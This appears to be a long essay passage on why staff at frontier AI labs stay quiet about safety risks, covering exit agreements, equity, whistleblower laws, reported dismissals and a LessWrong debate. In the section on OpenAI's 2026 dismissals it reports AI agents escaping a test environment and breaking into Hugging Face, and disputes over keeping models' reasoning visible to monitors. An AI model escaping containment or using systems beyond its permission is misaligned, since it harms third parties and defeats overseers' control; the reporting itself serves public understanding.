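The fourth demand would sometimes excuse disclosing company secrets, which goes well beyond a right to criticise. The signatories limited it by accepting that people should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed.

They also wrote that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity," while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

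Some readers had hoped for more about those risks. In *The Open Letter*, Hammond, a computer science professor at Northwestern University, called it baffling that people worried about the future of society should write about a piece of paper they had signed. Hammond thought they should speak out and that such capable people would always find other ways to earn money. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) was more sympathetic but also found few details. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in that day's New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, without proper testing. Microsoft denied it.

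Platformer also offered a possible reply, that the agreements prevented the signatories from saying more. That would explain leaving out details such as test results, but it explains less well why the letter gave only one sentence to the general case that AI is dangerous. On the same day, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly dismissed for leaking, published 165 pages on the path to superintelligence and its dangers, so a former employee could evidently say a good deal. Still, the signatories were making a request to employers about their rules, and breaking those rules to do so would have weakened their case. Readers of the letter could not tell whether the signatories were holding back alarming facts or had none.

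### A release that breaks company policy but no law

A hypothetical case makes the claim about the law easier to judge. Suppose a lab's published safety policy requires outside specialists to test a model's safeguards before release if the model can give expert help with making a biological weapon. An evaluator inside the company finds that a new model can do this. A rival has just launched a better product, so the company skips the outside test and releases the model on schedule. The evaluator wants to tell the government.

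*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) used almost the same example to explain why legal protection might need to cover more than lawbreaking. Bullock and Arnold explain that the most important protection for staff at frontier labs at the time was California's general whistleblower statute, which covered only reports of legal violations. After a disaster, a prosecutor might have found a broad criminal law that fitted the company's conduct, but the evaluator could hardly have relied on that beforehand. The company might well have been able to fire the evaluator for the report.

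California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert, changed this. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, so a company that violates its own framework breaks the law. To report a violation, the evaluator needs only reasonable cause to believe that it happened, and the company may not use a contract to prevent the report or punish the evaluator for making it.

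SB 53 protects reports of danger only where the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues describe only this protection, but the statute separately protects reports that a company has violated it, so the evaluator would not have to prove that the release could cause harm on that scale. The threshold still matters indirectly, because the framework the statute requires covers only catastrophic risks. If the company had broken a policy on children's safety, SB 53 would probably not apply.

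The company could also delete the rule on outside testing before the release, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days. The evaluator would then have to show reasonable cause to believe that the release posed a catastrophic danger. The same would be true at a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million, because it has no duty to follow a framework. Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, and they are modest. The maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

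In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this reading of the framework but agreed that the wording was "ambiguous". An employee who shared the watchdog's reading would have had a decent argument for reasonable cause, but might still have kept quiet because they were unsure whether a court would agree.

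In Europe the answer depends on whether the release breaks EU law. The EU's Whistleblowing Directive of 2019 protects people who report such breaches, and the AI Act builds on it. Bommasani and colleagues also mention a right to complain to a market surveillance authority about infringements of the Act. Breaking a company policy is not in itself an infringement, but skipping the outside test might violate the Act's requirement that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models assess and reduce serious risks. The Act became law in August 2024, with its whistleblower protection due to apply from August 2026. An evaluator employed in San Francisco would probably get little protection, because the Directive operates through the national laws of EU countries.

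The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would protect people who report federal lawbreaking or any failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger from AI. SB 53 is a state law, so breaching it would not count as federal lawbreaking. The evaluator would therefore have to argue that help with biological weapons was a substantial and specific danger and that releasing the model without the outside test was an inappropriate response.

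Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that no comparable federal whistleblower law includes that second requirement, and that a company could cite almost any precaution as its response. In the evaluator's case, the company might say that its own staff had tested the safeguards. Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want Congress to remove the phrase and add violations of state AI laws.

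| Law or bill | Whom it protects | Who may receive the report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues in similar roles with power to investigate | In force |
| EU AI Act and Whistleblowing Directive | People who learn of breaches through their work | Company channels and public authorities; the public in limited cases | In force |
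| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, and colleagues with power to act | Still a bill in August 2026 |

Other California employees, such as an engineer on an unrelated product, could report the release under the protection of the state's older whistleblower statute, because breaking the framework is now illegal. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed the federal bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which was its best chance of reaching a vote that year.

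Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect the evaluator for going to a newspaper. Bullock and Arnold say the federal bill would probably not cover highly speculative fears about the future either. That leaves out much of what people at the labs say worries them most. A researcher who thinks the whole industry is on course to lose control of AI may have no broken rule or specific danger to report.

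### How much of the silence contracts explain

After OpenAI's reversal, five of its former employees signed the Right to Warn letter by name and two more signed anonymously. In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, as Fortune (2025) reported. One of them, Todor Markov, called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said he had lied to employees about how much he knew of company practices. A former employee would be very unlikely to say that in public while a non-disparagement agreement put their shares at risk.

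The two groups include at most 19 people. OpenAI has not said how many people it released, so the share who spoke is unknown. The press coverage that led to the release also made speaking out easier, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the release itself. Some who stayed quiet may have had no complaint. Platformer's impression was that most OpenAI employees were content in June 2024.

Four OpenAI employees signed the letter anonymously. Exit agreements bind people only after they leave, and a confidentiality agreement does not forbid anyone from signing a letter that contains no secrets. The four presumably hid their names because they feared for their jobs, their future shares or their relationships at work. Outside experts also soften their warnings, though most have no contract with a lab to worry about.

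This shows that people can stay silent without a contract, but contracts may still have an effect. A contract may be the only thing stopping a former employee who has savings and a new career, while a colleague who would lose a work visa along with the job may stay silent with or without one.

The legal force of a contract can matter less than what people believe about it. Bullock and Arnold think that courts might refuse to enforce a broad agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but that the threat of a lawsuit could still deter one. Gitau and colleagues criticise the federal bill for the same reason. It would void a restrictive contract once someone had made a protected report, which does little for employees who read the contract and decide not to report. They suggest copying a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, which makes it unlawful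 to impede whistleblowers, whether or not a contract stopped anyone.

Fear of enforcement is sometimes justified. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, wrote a book criticizing the company, its parent Meta used an arbitration clause to bar her from promoting the book. Transformer reports that on stage in London in 2025, she theatrically sealed her lips and gestured for another speaker to answer whenever the conversation came close to Facebook.

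Contracts probably explain why people withhold details better than why they withhold opinions. They also explain well why people who left OpenAI before May 2024 avoided criticising it. They don't explain well why a current employee who thinks AI could kill everyone has never said so in public, since that opinion is rarely a trade secret.

### Shares and public listings

Shares can discourage staff from speaking out even when no agreement mentions criticism. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, with 44% to 57% of it, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000, in equity. Because shares vest over time and staff can sell them only at certain times, an employee may have several years' salary tied up in the company. Anyone who loses the job also loses any unvested shares. The fear of losing equity that AI workers reported in Movchan's survey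 is therefore plausible.

Legal remedies may not make up for such a loss. The federal bill would give a successful whistleblower twice the back pay owed, but leaves unclear whether back pay includes shares. An engineer who earned $557,000 a year, half of it in equity, and won a case after a year out of work would receive $557,000, one year's normal pay, if back pay means cash alone. If it includes shares, the award would be $1,114,000. The engineer could also claim lost shares as damages, but courts have called such losses speculative, and one recently held that stock options are not wages.

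Large shareholdings might also make staff want to protect the company's value. In November 2023, a large majority of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign unless the board reinstated Altman. Platformer linked the threat partly to employees' equity, which stood to be worth millions of dollars if the company was more commercial. No contract required them to make the threat, but many may simply have preferred Altman to the board.

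An employee's own loss from a fall in the share price is probably a weak reason for silence. If an employee owns $2 million in shares and a public warning cuts the company's value by 1%, the employee loses $20,000, whereas OpenAI's exit agreement put the full $2 million at risk. Colleagues' losses could matter more. A thousand colleagues with similar holdings would lose $20 million between them, and they would know which employee to blame.

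A stock market listing removes one way for a company to put pressure on employees. Vox explains that employees with vested shares in a listed company can sell them on the market without waiting for the company to arrange a tender offer. They still have to keep their jobs to receive any unvested shares.

A lab that lists its shares also becomes subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law that protects employees of public companies who report fraud against shareholders. If the lab in the biological weapons case had told investors that it always followed its safety policy, the evaluator might be able to report the skipped test as a deception of shareholders. Such a report would warn the government about the danger only indirectly, but it might give the evaluator more protection than a direct warning would.

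If shares that are hard to sell were the main cause of silence, staff at Google DeepMind should be more outspoken than staff at privately held labs, since its parent company has been publicly traded for many years. Only two of the 13 people who signed the Right to Warn letter came from Google DeepMind. That may be because Kokotajlo, who helped to organise the letter, presumably started with people he knew from OpenAI.

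## Fear of dismissal and of damage to a career

Employees whose shares are safe can still lose their jobs. Most OpenAI staff work at will, according to Transformer, so the company can dismiss them at any time without having to show misconduct.

### Penalties short of dismissal

Some insiders expect consequences that are milder than dismissal and harder to prove. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* quotes one who thought that using an official reporting channel would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". In a reply below the post, AIWI gave an example from whistleblowing in general, in which a company moves the person who complained to another team and leaves those responsible for the misconduct in place.

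A researcher at a frontier lab who objected to a launch might, a few months later, see a promising project go to someone else or stop being invited to launch meetings. Either could have an innocent explanation, so the researcher couldn't prove it was a punishment and might not even be sure. Being sidelined could also end their usefulness as a critic, since someone who no longer works with the newest models has little to report about them.

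Engineers in other companies describe similar professional consequences. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) summarises a study based on in-depth interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations. The engineers readily identified problems such as inaccurate outputs, unfair automated decisions and hard-to-explain systems. Many described safeguards they wanted to add but felt unable to because of obstacles such as box-ticking compliance, commercial pressure, deadlines, and rewards for speed over rigour. Alessia Vlasceanu, the lead researcher, said that the engineers worked in places where "raising concerns costs you professionally".

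The university's announcement doesn't give the number of interviewees or how many mentioned each obstacle. The problems they raised are also more ordinary than the loss of control over AI that worries many people at frontier labs. But the study suggests that safety work can hurt an engineer's career even when nobody retaliates. If one engineer spends a week on an extra safety check while a colleague ships a feature, the colleague may get the promotion. A rule against retaliation would not help the first engineer, because no manager meant to punish them.

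People also fear for their careers beyond their current employer. Fear of being blacklisted was the reason AI workers chose most often in Movchan's survey, and Beri and Baker suggest that the small size of the AI industry may raise the social cost of whistleblowing. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so if two or three of them refused to hire a specialist, that person would have few places left to do the same work. It is hard to say how often this happens, because a company that turns down a known critic does not have to explain why, and the critic may have interviewed badly.

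### Reporting channels that staff do not know or trust

AIWI found that many of the current and former insiders it interviewed did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting channel, which should reduce these risks. One said they were not well informed about the procedures and found it "uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed, so the quotations don't show how common this view is among insiders. It used them to launch a campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

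Discomfort about asking can be enough to keep a concern from reaching anyone. Suppose an engineer on a team of five learns, ten days before a launch, that the team has skipped a safety test. The engineer knows that the company has a reporting channel but not who reads the reports, whether they are anonymous, or whether skipping a test counts as misconduct. The engineer could ask human resources or the legal department, but only five people know about the test, so a question about whistleblowing that week would nearly amount to a report. Without ever deciding to stay silent, the engineer waits to find out more, and the company releases the model in the meantime.

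A published policy would solve that problem, because the engineer could read it at home. When AIWI began its campaign in 2025, OpenAI was the only one of the six companies it was tracking that had published one. OpenAI had done so in October 2024, after the row over its exit agreements. By the end of 2025, Anthropic was preparing to publish its own.

Staff may also distrust a policy they have read. Transformer found that OpenAI's policy offered few specific protections and noted that reports go through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company in any resulting dispute. An employee might reasonably wonder whose interests those lawyers would represent. AIWI adds that some companies send reports straight to the managers involved in the misconduct.

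Distrust of internal channels matters because most people seem to raise concerns inside the company first. According to AIWI, three-quarters of the people who have received awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme first tried to deal with the problem internally. Employees who distrust these channels could go to a regulator or a journalist instead, but those feel like much bigger steps, and many will presumably take neither.

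Even contact with an outside adviser can look risky. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company, which he declined to name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. Anonymity in the press also has limits. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* summarises a February 2026 report, based on a single unnamed source, that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to the company's Slack messages, email and documents. According to the report, the team gave it news articles based on leaks, and it identified employees who had had access to the leaked information. Access to a document doesn't prove that someone leaked it, so employees who have leaked nothing may worry as much as those who have.

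No major AI company had published figures on how many reports it received or what happened to the people who made them. Staff therefore had to judge the risk of reporting a concern from what they heard about colleagues.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, soon identified as Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three had publicly voiced alarm while working there. Balesni had posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

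They had also been arguing within OpenAI about how it should design its models. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a later Wall Street Journal report, describes a dispute over new designs that might let models reason for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such designs. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, and Balesni discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about the proposal, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

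Korbak had a different reason to be in touch with Greenblatt. In July, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, conduct a limited investigation, and METR hired Greenblatt to help analyse the logs. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation. He says he messaged Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

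On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages with him to delete automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

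In its first statement, the company said that they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the accusation was of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI has not said publicly what the information was.

The three say the company never explained this to them in writing either. Korbak says it told him he had used "unsanctioned channels" to communicate with a third party, though talking to METR was his job. Balesni says it told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the reason it gave was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. A spokeswoman said the company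 did not object to the access itself, and that the use of Signal, which it had not approved, was not the only reason for the dismissals. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety committee and other overseers. OpenAI replied the next day in a statement, printed in full in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The company said the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It also said it generally keeps employment matters private.

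Critics think OpenAI used a leak as an excuse for the dismissals. "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," said Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, in Common Dreams. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) note that two days before the dismissals, OpenAI signed an accord that committed it to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. It then reportedly dismissed people for sharing information with evaluators.

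The company's account is partly plausible. A leak about the design of an unreleased model would prompt an investigation at almost any technology firm, and disappearing messages remove evidence that could settle whether anyone leaked. Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which is also plausible. OpenAI had evidently tolerated sharp public criticism from Korbak and Balesni before the investigation. The main weakness in OpenAI's account is its lack of detail. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, is inclined to believe the researchers because of OpenAI's record, but accepts that mishandling information could mean anything from a pretext to something no employer could overlook. Balesni said that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation" mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three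 safety researchers over Signal chats*. Managers might also investigate a real leak in good faith and still be less forgiving towards people who had been giving them trouble.

The effect on colleagues doesn't depend much on which account is right. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but such fear would make sense, because OpenAI's staff do not know exactly what the three did wrong. The offence could have been using Signal, talking too freely with auditors, or the months of argument. A cautious employee who cannot tell which it was may stop using Signal, say less to auditors and stop arguing, even if OpenAI wanted only the first.

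In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody would have to guess. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. It later announced that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. Such access is less useful if employees are nervous around the auditors, and Wang said she worried that they would be too afraid to say what was really going on.

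### Earlier dismissals

Leopold Aschenbrenner's case in 2024 was similar. Woo and Palazzolo of The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner, who worked on a safety team, and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner later gave his side in a podcast interview. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* recounts that he first received a formal warning after he took concerns about the company's security to the board. The alleged leak was a document he had shared with three outside researchers and considered harmless, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He said the company had made it explicit that his security memo was a major reason for the dismissal. OpenAI replied that the concerns he had raised were not the reason, NDTV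 reported.

If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, he had used the proper channel, the board, which oversees management. His dismissal would then discourage colleagues more than a dismissal for talking to a reporter. Thezvi suggests that the case may also have influenced how OpenAI handled the 2026 dismissals, because giving Aschenbrenner an explicit reason had made the company look worse.

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who led the team that writes the rules for using its products. Mint's *OpenAI executive who opposed ‘adult mode’ fired for sexual discrimination* reports that she had told colleagues she opposed a planned ChatGPT feature for erotic content. She doubted that OpenAI could keep teenagers from seeing the content, and thought its measures against child exploitation content were too weak. OpenAI denied that her dismissal was linked to her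 objections and cited sexual discrimination, an allegation she disputes. Members of OpenAI's advisory council on well-being and several other employees had also raised concerns about the feature. It would help to know what happened to those employees.

Timnit Gebru, a leader of Google's ethical AI team, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. According to AIWI, her manager had approved the research before executives blocked publication and pushed her out. Google said she had resigned. Jeff Dean, then its head of AI, told staff that the paper had not met the company's bar for publication and that Google had not accepted Gebru's conditions for staying. The case led to an open letter with 7,000 signatures and questions from members of Congress.

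In all of these cases the employer denied punishing dissent, but an employer would deny it whether or not it was true. Colleagues mostly see only that someone objected and was soon gone, as in Morrison and Milliken's example of the missed promotion. A few ambiguous cases over six years could therefore frighten many people, even if each employer was telling the truth.

### What happened to people who spoke

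AIWI also collects whistleblower cases, partly so that insiders can see what happened to others before deciding whether to speak up. It searched for all known cases at leading AI and technology companies, found more than 70, and has so far published the 22 it considered most relevant to AI safety or frontier AI companies. It worked from public information and invited the whistleblowers, but not the companies, to review the drafts.

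Only six of the 22 cases involve named people: Gebru, Kokotajlo, Jack Poulson, Frances Haugen, Shane Jones and Lukasz Krupski. Poulson resigned from Google over a censored search engine for China, and Haugen disclosed internal Facebook documents. Jones took complaints about Microsoft's image generator to a federal regulator and the Senate, and still works at the company. Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but remains unemployed. Haugen's and Krupski's cases did not concern frontier AI models. According to AIWI, three of the six founded organisations that now work on AI accountability.

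AIWI concludes that the personal outcomes are "not universally negative". That is true of these six cases, but they give little basis for predicting what will happen to anyone else. People may also found an organisation because they can't or don't want to return to their old field. The other 16 cases are disclosures to journalists by unnamed insiders between March 2025 and February 2026, six about OpenAI and five about xAI. Those insiders may all have kept their jobs, or some may have lost them.

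Outcomes look worse in Beri and Baker's 30 cases from many industries. The employer or others retaliated against 17 to 20 of the 30 whistleblowers, and six to nine lost their jobs unjustly. The ranges reflect cases where the record was unclear. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 13 to 17 of them and helped the careers of five to nine. At least 13 of the 30 spoke up despite fearing retaliation. Beri and Baker drew the cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, and they warn that the sample leans towards famous cases and leaves out people whose reports had no effect.

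Many current employees of frontier labs have spoken publicly and kept their jobs. The largest group signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July 2026 statement with 1,171 signatories. It warned of "a real risk" that AI development could outrun human understanding and control, and it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of that development. Wang, who signed it, later put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all frontier lab employees.

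Signing the statement probably took little courage. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that both companies reacted warmly. The statement shows that staff can voice a serious fear in public when their managers share it, but it gives little evidence about criticism that managers would rather not hear.

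A few people who spoke publicly and stayed at their labs provide a better test. Neel Nanda signed the Right to Warn letter by name in 2024, and AIWI still listed Nanda as a Google DeepMind employee in 2026. Joshua Achiam, who had defended confidentiality in 2024, publicly criticised OpenAI in 2025 for subpoenaing nonprofits that had opposed it, and was still at the company in July 2026. Evan Hubinger has talked openly about the risk of extinction while working at Anthropic. But Korbak and Balesni would also have been on this list until the end of September 2026.

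### Why the average risk is unknown

Neither group is a sound basis for estimating the danger of speaking up. In an invented example, 1,000 people at the labs criticise their employer's safety decisions in a year, and the employers dismiss 20, quietly sideline 80 and leave 900 alone. The risk of some penalty is then 10%, and the risk of dismissal is 2%.

Dismissals are more likely to make the news than uneventful conversations with a manager, so public cases can overstate the risk of speaking up. For example, if 1,000 people raised concerns, employers might dismiss 20, sideline 80 and do no harm to the other 900. A researcher who collects public cases might find ten of the people dismissed, four of those sidelined and six of those unharmed. In that collection, 70% of critics suffered for speaking, compared with 10% of all 1,000. A list of critics who still work at the labs could understate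 the risk, because it would omit everyone who was dismissed, and the sidelined critics would look much like everyone else. Either list could mislead even if every detail in it were accurate.

Even a complete count of those who spoke would not show the risk to those who kept quiet, because people who expect to get away with criticism are more likely to offer it. A senior researcher whom rival labs would readily hire faces less danger than a junior colleague on a visa. If the junior colleague stays silent, the risk measured among those who spoke will understate the danger to the people who were most afraid. The risk also depends on the subject. An employee can learn from the July statement that it is safe to ask governments for help in slowing AI down, without learning whether it is safe to tell an auditor about a failed test.

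Even a 2% chance of dismissal could keep people quiet. For an engineer who earns $557,000 a year and would need a year to find another job, that risk amounts to an expected loss of about $11,000 each time they speak up. The engineer would bear that loss alone, while any benefit from a safer launch would go mostly to other people.

The companies could reduce the uncertainty. AIWI has asked them to publish how many reports they receive, how each one ended and how many people later complained of retaliation. Those figures would miss subtler retaliation, such as quietly giving someone's project to a colleague, but regular anonymous surveys of staff who had made a report could detect some of it.

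## Keeping quiet in order to keep influence inside a company

Some insiders who could afford to lose their jobs still avoid speaking bluntly in public, because they think they can do more for safety as a trusted colleague than as a critic. Many of the lab employees who spoke to Gladstone gave a version of this reason. It is a form of prosocial silence, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. My work at this company reduces the risk from AI.
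2. If I said in public how dangerous I think the situation is, I could lose influence over the company's decisions, or its permission to speak publicly at all.
3. Eminent people outside the company already give the same warning, so one more voice would add little.
4. I should therefore be careful about what I say in public.

The argument for keeping quiet to preserve influence applies only to public statements. If anything, it gives employees who accept it more reason to argue with managers in private, since unused influence doesn't make AI any safer. It doesn't justify staying quiet in meetings to protect that influence further.

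### The LessWrong exchange of September 2025

The fullest public debate about this argument began on LessWrong on 19 September 2025 with *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (Buteau and Bagiński, 2025). The post addressed people who had joined a lab to make AI safer, who thought the race between labs unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or disempowerment, and who would prefer a ban on AGI. It asked them to say so publicly, in words outsiders could understand. It did not ask them to resign, and it accepted that a researcher could support a ban that applied to every company while helping their own lab to win until one came.

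Their main reason was that people can't agree to stop unless they know others would accept the agreement, and they can't learn this if views are shared only with friends. They also thought that a quiet employee is easy to corrupt. Each small compromise looks sensible at the time, and eventually "if I leave, someone worse will replace me" can justify almost anything. Outsiders also cannot tell a silent employee with a plan from one who simply likes the work and the salary.

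Buteau, who posts as Ishual, added a dialogue based on many private conversations with friends, in which a friend who works at a lab won't publicly call for an international agreement. Buteau argues that asking for a rule that binds every company is more loyal than asking one's own company to accept a handicap. The friend accepts the argument but says "the vibes are all wrong" and worries about losing face, and perhaps the job. This is Buteau's retelling, so it is weak evidence of what the friends thought. Still, the friend never mentions keeping influence over the company's decisions.

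Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had signed the Right to Warn letter by name, wrote the most detailed defence of caution in the comments on *Safety researchers should take a public stance*. He thought a ban was nowhere near politically feasible and that governments would probably implement one badly. He also thought AI might be made safe without one. If he campaigned for a policy, he would pick one with a better chance of success.

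Nanda expected a public call for a ban either to go unnoticed or to annoy people at the lab. His main concern was that senior managers would start to see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers" and listen to all of them less. He was sure this had already happened to some extent after several waves of safety staff left OpenAI. He worried less about dismissal, since a lab that fired someone for their opinions would risk creating a martyr. He accepted that critics might find his position suspicious, but asked them to remember that "disagreement is also a plausible hypothesis".

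On the ban itself, then, Nanda was withholding nothing, because he did not favour one.

Nate Soares, who had just co-written a book arguing for a global halt, replied that lawmakers look to the labs for signs of danger. He considered "there's lots of risk" a very different message from "please shut everyone down, including me". It would be natural for a worried employee to say the second, so officials notice when nobody does, as several of them had told Soares. If each employee leaves the warning to outsiders, officials may conclude that the people closest to the technology aren't alarmed.

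Nanda doubted that a few more voices would help when Geoffrey Hinton was already saying such things and the labs' chief executives were not. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 of the labs' thousands of employees joined in. Soares agreed that 50 would be hard to reach, but he thought that even 12 respected people at one lab could shift its Overton window, the range of positions people can voice without losing respectability. That might eventually let the head of the lab say the same, he thought. Nanda answered that if the aim was to change a lab's culture, an internal memo would do it at less risk. Soares accepted that for a low-profile researcher, an earnest attempt of that kind was probably even better than a public statement.

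By this point they disagreed much less than when they started. What remained was mostly about people with an audience.

A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind, who had once shared Nanda's view, sided with Soares. They had come to think that almost everyone worries about public relations because everyone else seems to, so working quietly on the inside may reinforce the taboo. While at OpenAI, they had felt "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, even during a period when they hardly cared whether they kept the job.

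### Company control of press appearances

Nanda also explained his understanding of how employees get permission to speak. Large companies let employees talk to journalists or go on podcasts if the company trusts them not to cause a damaging headline. Communications departments often require the right to edit a podcast before it comes out, and the hosts have a reason to agree because they want to interview other employees later. Speakers can say somewhat more in technical language, because "self-exfiltration", for instance, sounds less alarming than an AI escaping from the data centre.

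Someone who causes trouble probably won't get permission again. Nanda could imagine a lab firing a researcher who repeatedly went on prominent podcasts against instructions and said inflammatory things. He thought a provocative social media post was a much smaller matter, even if it went viral.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that from about 2022, companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI also restricted what staff could publish and post. A former employee described OpenAI's review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. The former employee said this affected which projects people were willing to take on, so some researchers may avoid a subject before they have any finding to withhold.

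Nanda advised audiences to assume that anyone who represents a large company is not fully speaking their mind. He was a little sad that viewers of his own interviews might draw the wrong conclusions, but thought the tradeoff was worthwhile. His advice is sound but of limited use to the audience. A researcher who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% could give the same measured interview as one who puts it at 50%, and a listener who knows that both are holding back still can't tell them apart.

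Soares wanted researchers to mention in passing, in every interview, that they thought the whole situation was ridiculous and that stopping would be better. If a company stopped allowing a researcher to give interviews because of such remarks, he would call it "alignmentwashing", meaning that the company was using its safety researchers to make dangerous work look responsible. He thought the researcher should challenge the first warning, which might just be bureaucratic habit. If the company stood by it, he leaned towards having the researcher resign and publicly explain why.

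Nanda thought Soares was reading too much into an ordinary media policy. The job of the people who approve interviews is to protect the company's image, and their caution reveals little about whether engineers will adopt a safer technique or what executives will do in a crisis. This is a good point, but it also weakens the second premise of the argument for caution. If the parts of a company are so loosely connected, annoying the press office should not greatly reduce a researcher's influence with the engineers. Nanda's worry holds only if the annoyance reaches senior managers and they blame safety staff for it.

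### Staff who answered by stating their views

Several lab employees responded by doing at least part of what the post asked. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to stop it from killing everyone "seems really bad", and that he wished people could coordinate not to do so.

An employee who worked on making Anthropic's models more capable called humanity's approach to AI "incredibly reckless". They were about 70% confident that a worldwide moratorium of a few decades would be a substantial improvement, though they would probably prefer a slowdown by a factor of five to ten with the option of a pause. They regularly said such things inside Anthropic and found that it did them little harm, but they didn't expect the same at other labs.

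Others held milder views. An employee who felt good about accelerating AI at OpenAI saw only a tiny chance that superintelligence would kill or disempower humanity in the next few decades. The employee opposed a pause but would happily support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance. Another commenter, who agreed with Nanda, had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause but now thought it premature. They feared that early calls would use up political will that might support a better-timed pause later.

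Readers disagreed about what Gao's statement meant. Nanda thought it said only that coordination would be nice if possible, which someone opposed to a government ban could accept. Another reader took it as support for stopping the race even if that required substantial sacrifices. Nanda knew that Gao's views were stronger than his literal words. So even when an employee speaks out, a lawmaker may be unsure what the employee wants.

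### When speaking is worth the risk

The disagreement between Nanda and Soares is partly about quantities, and a simple comparison makes them easier to see. Let S be the value of a public statement, I the value of the influence that the speaker could lose, and q the chance of losing it. The speaker should go ahead if

S > q × I.

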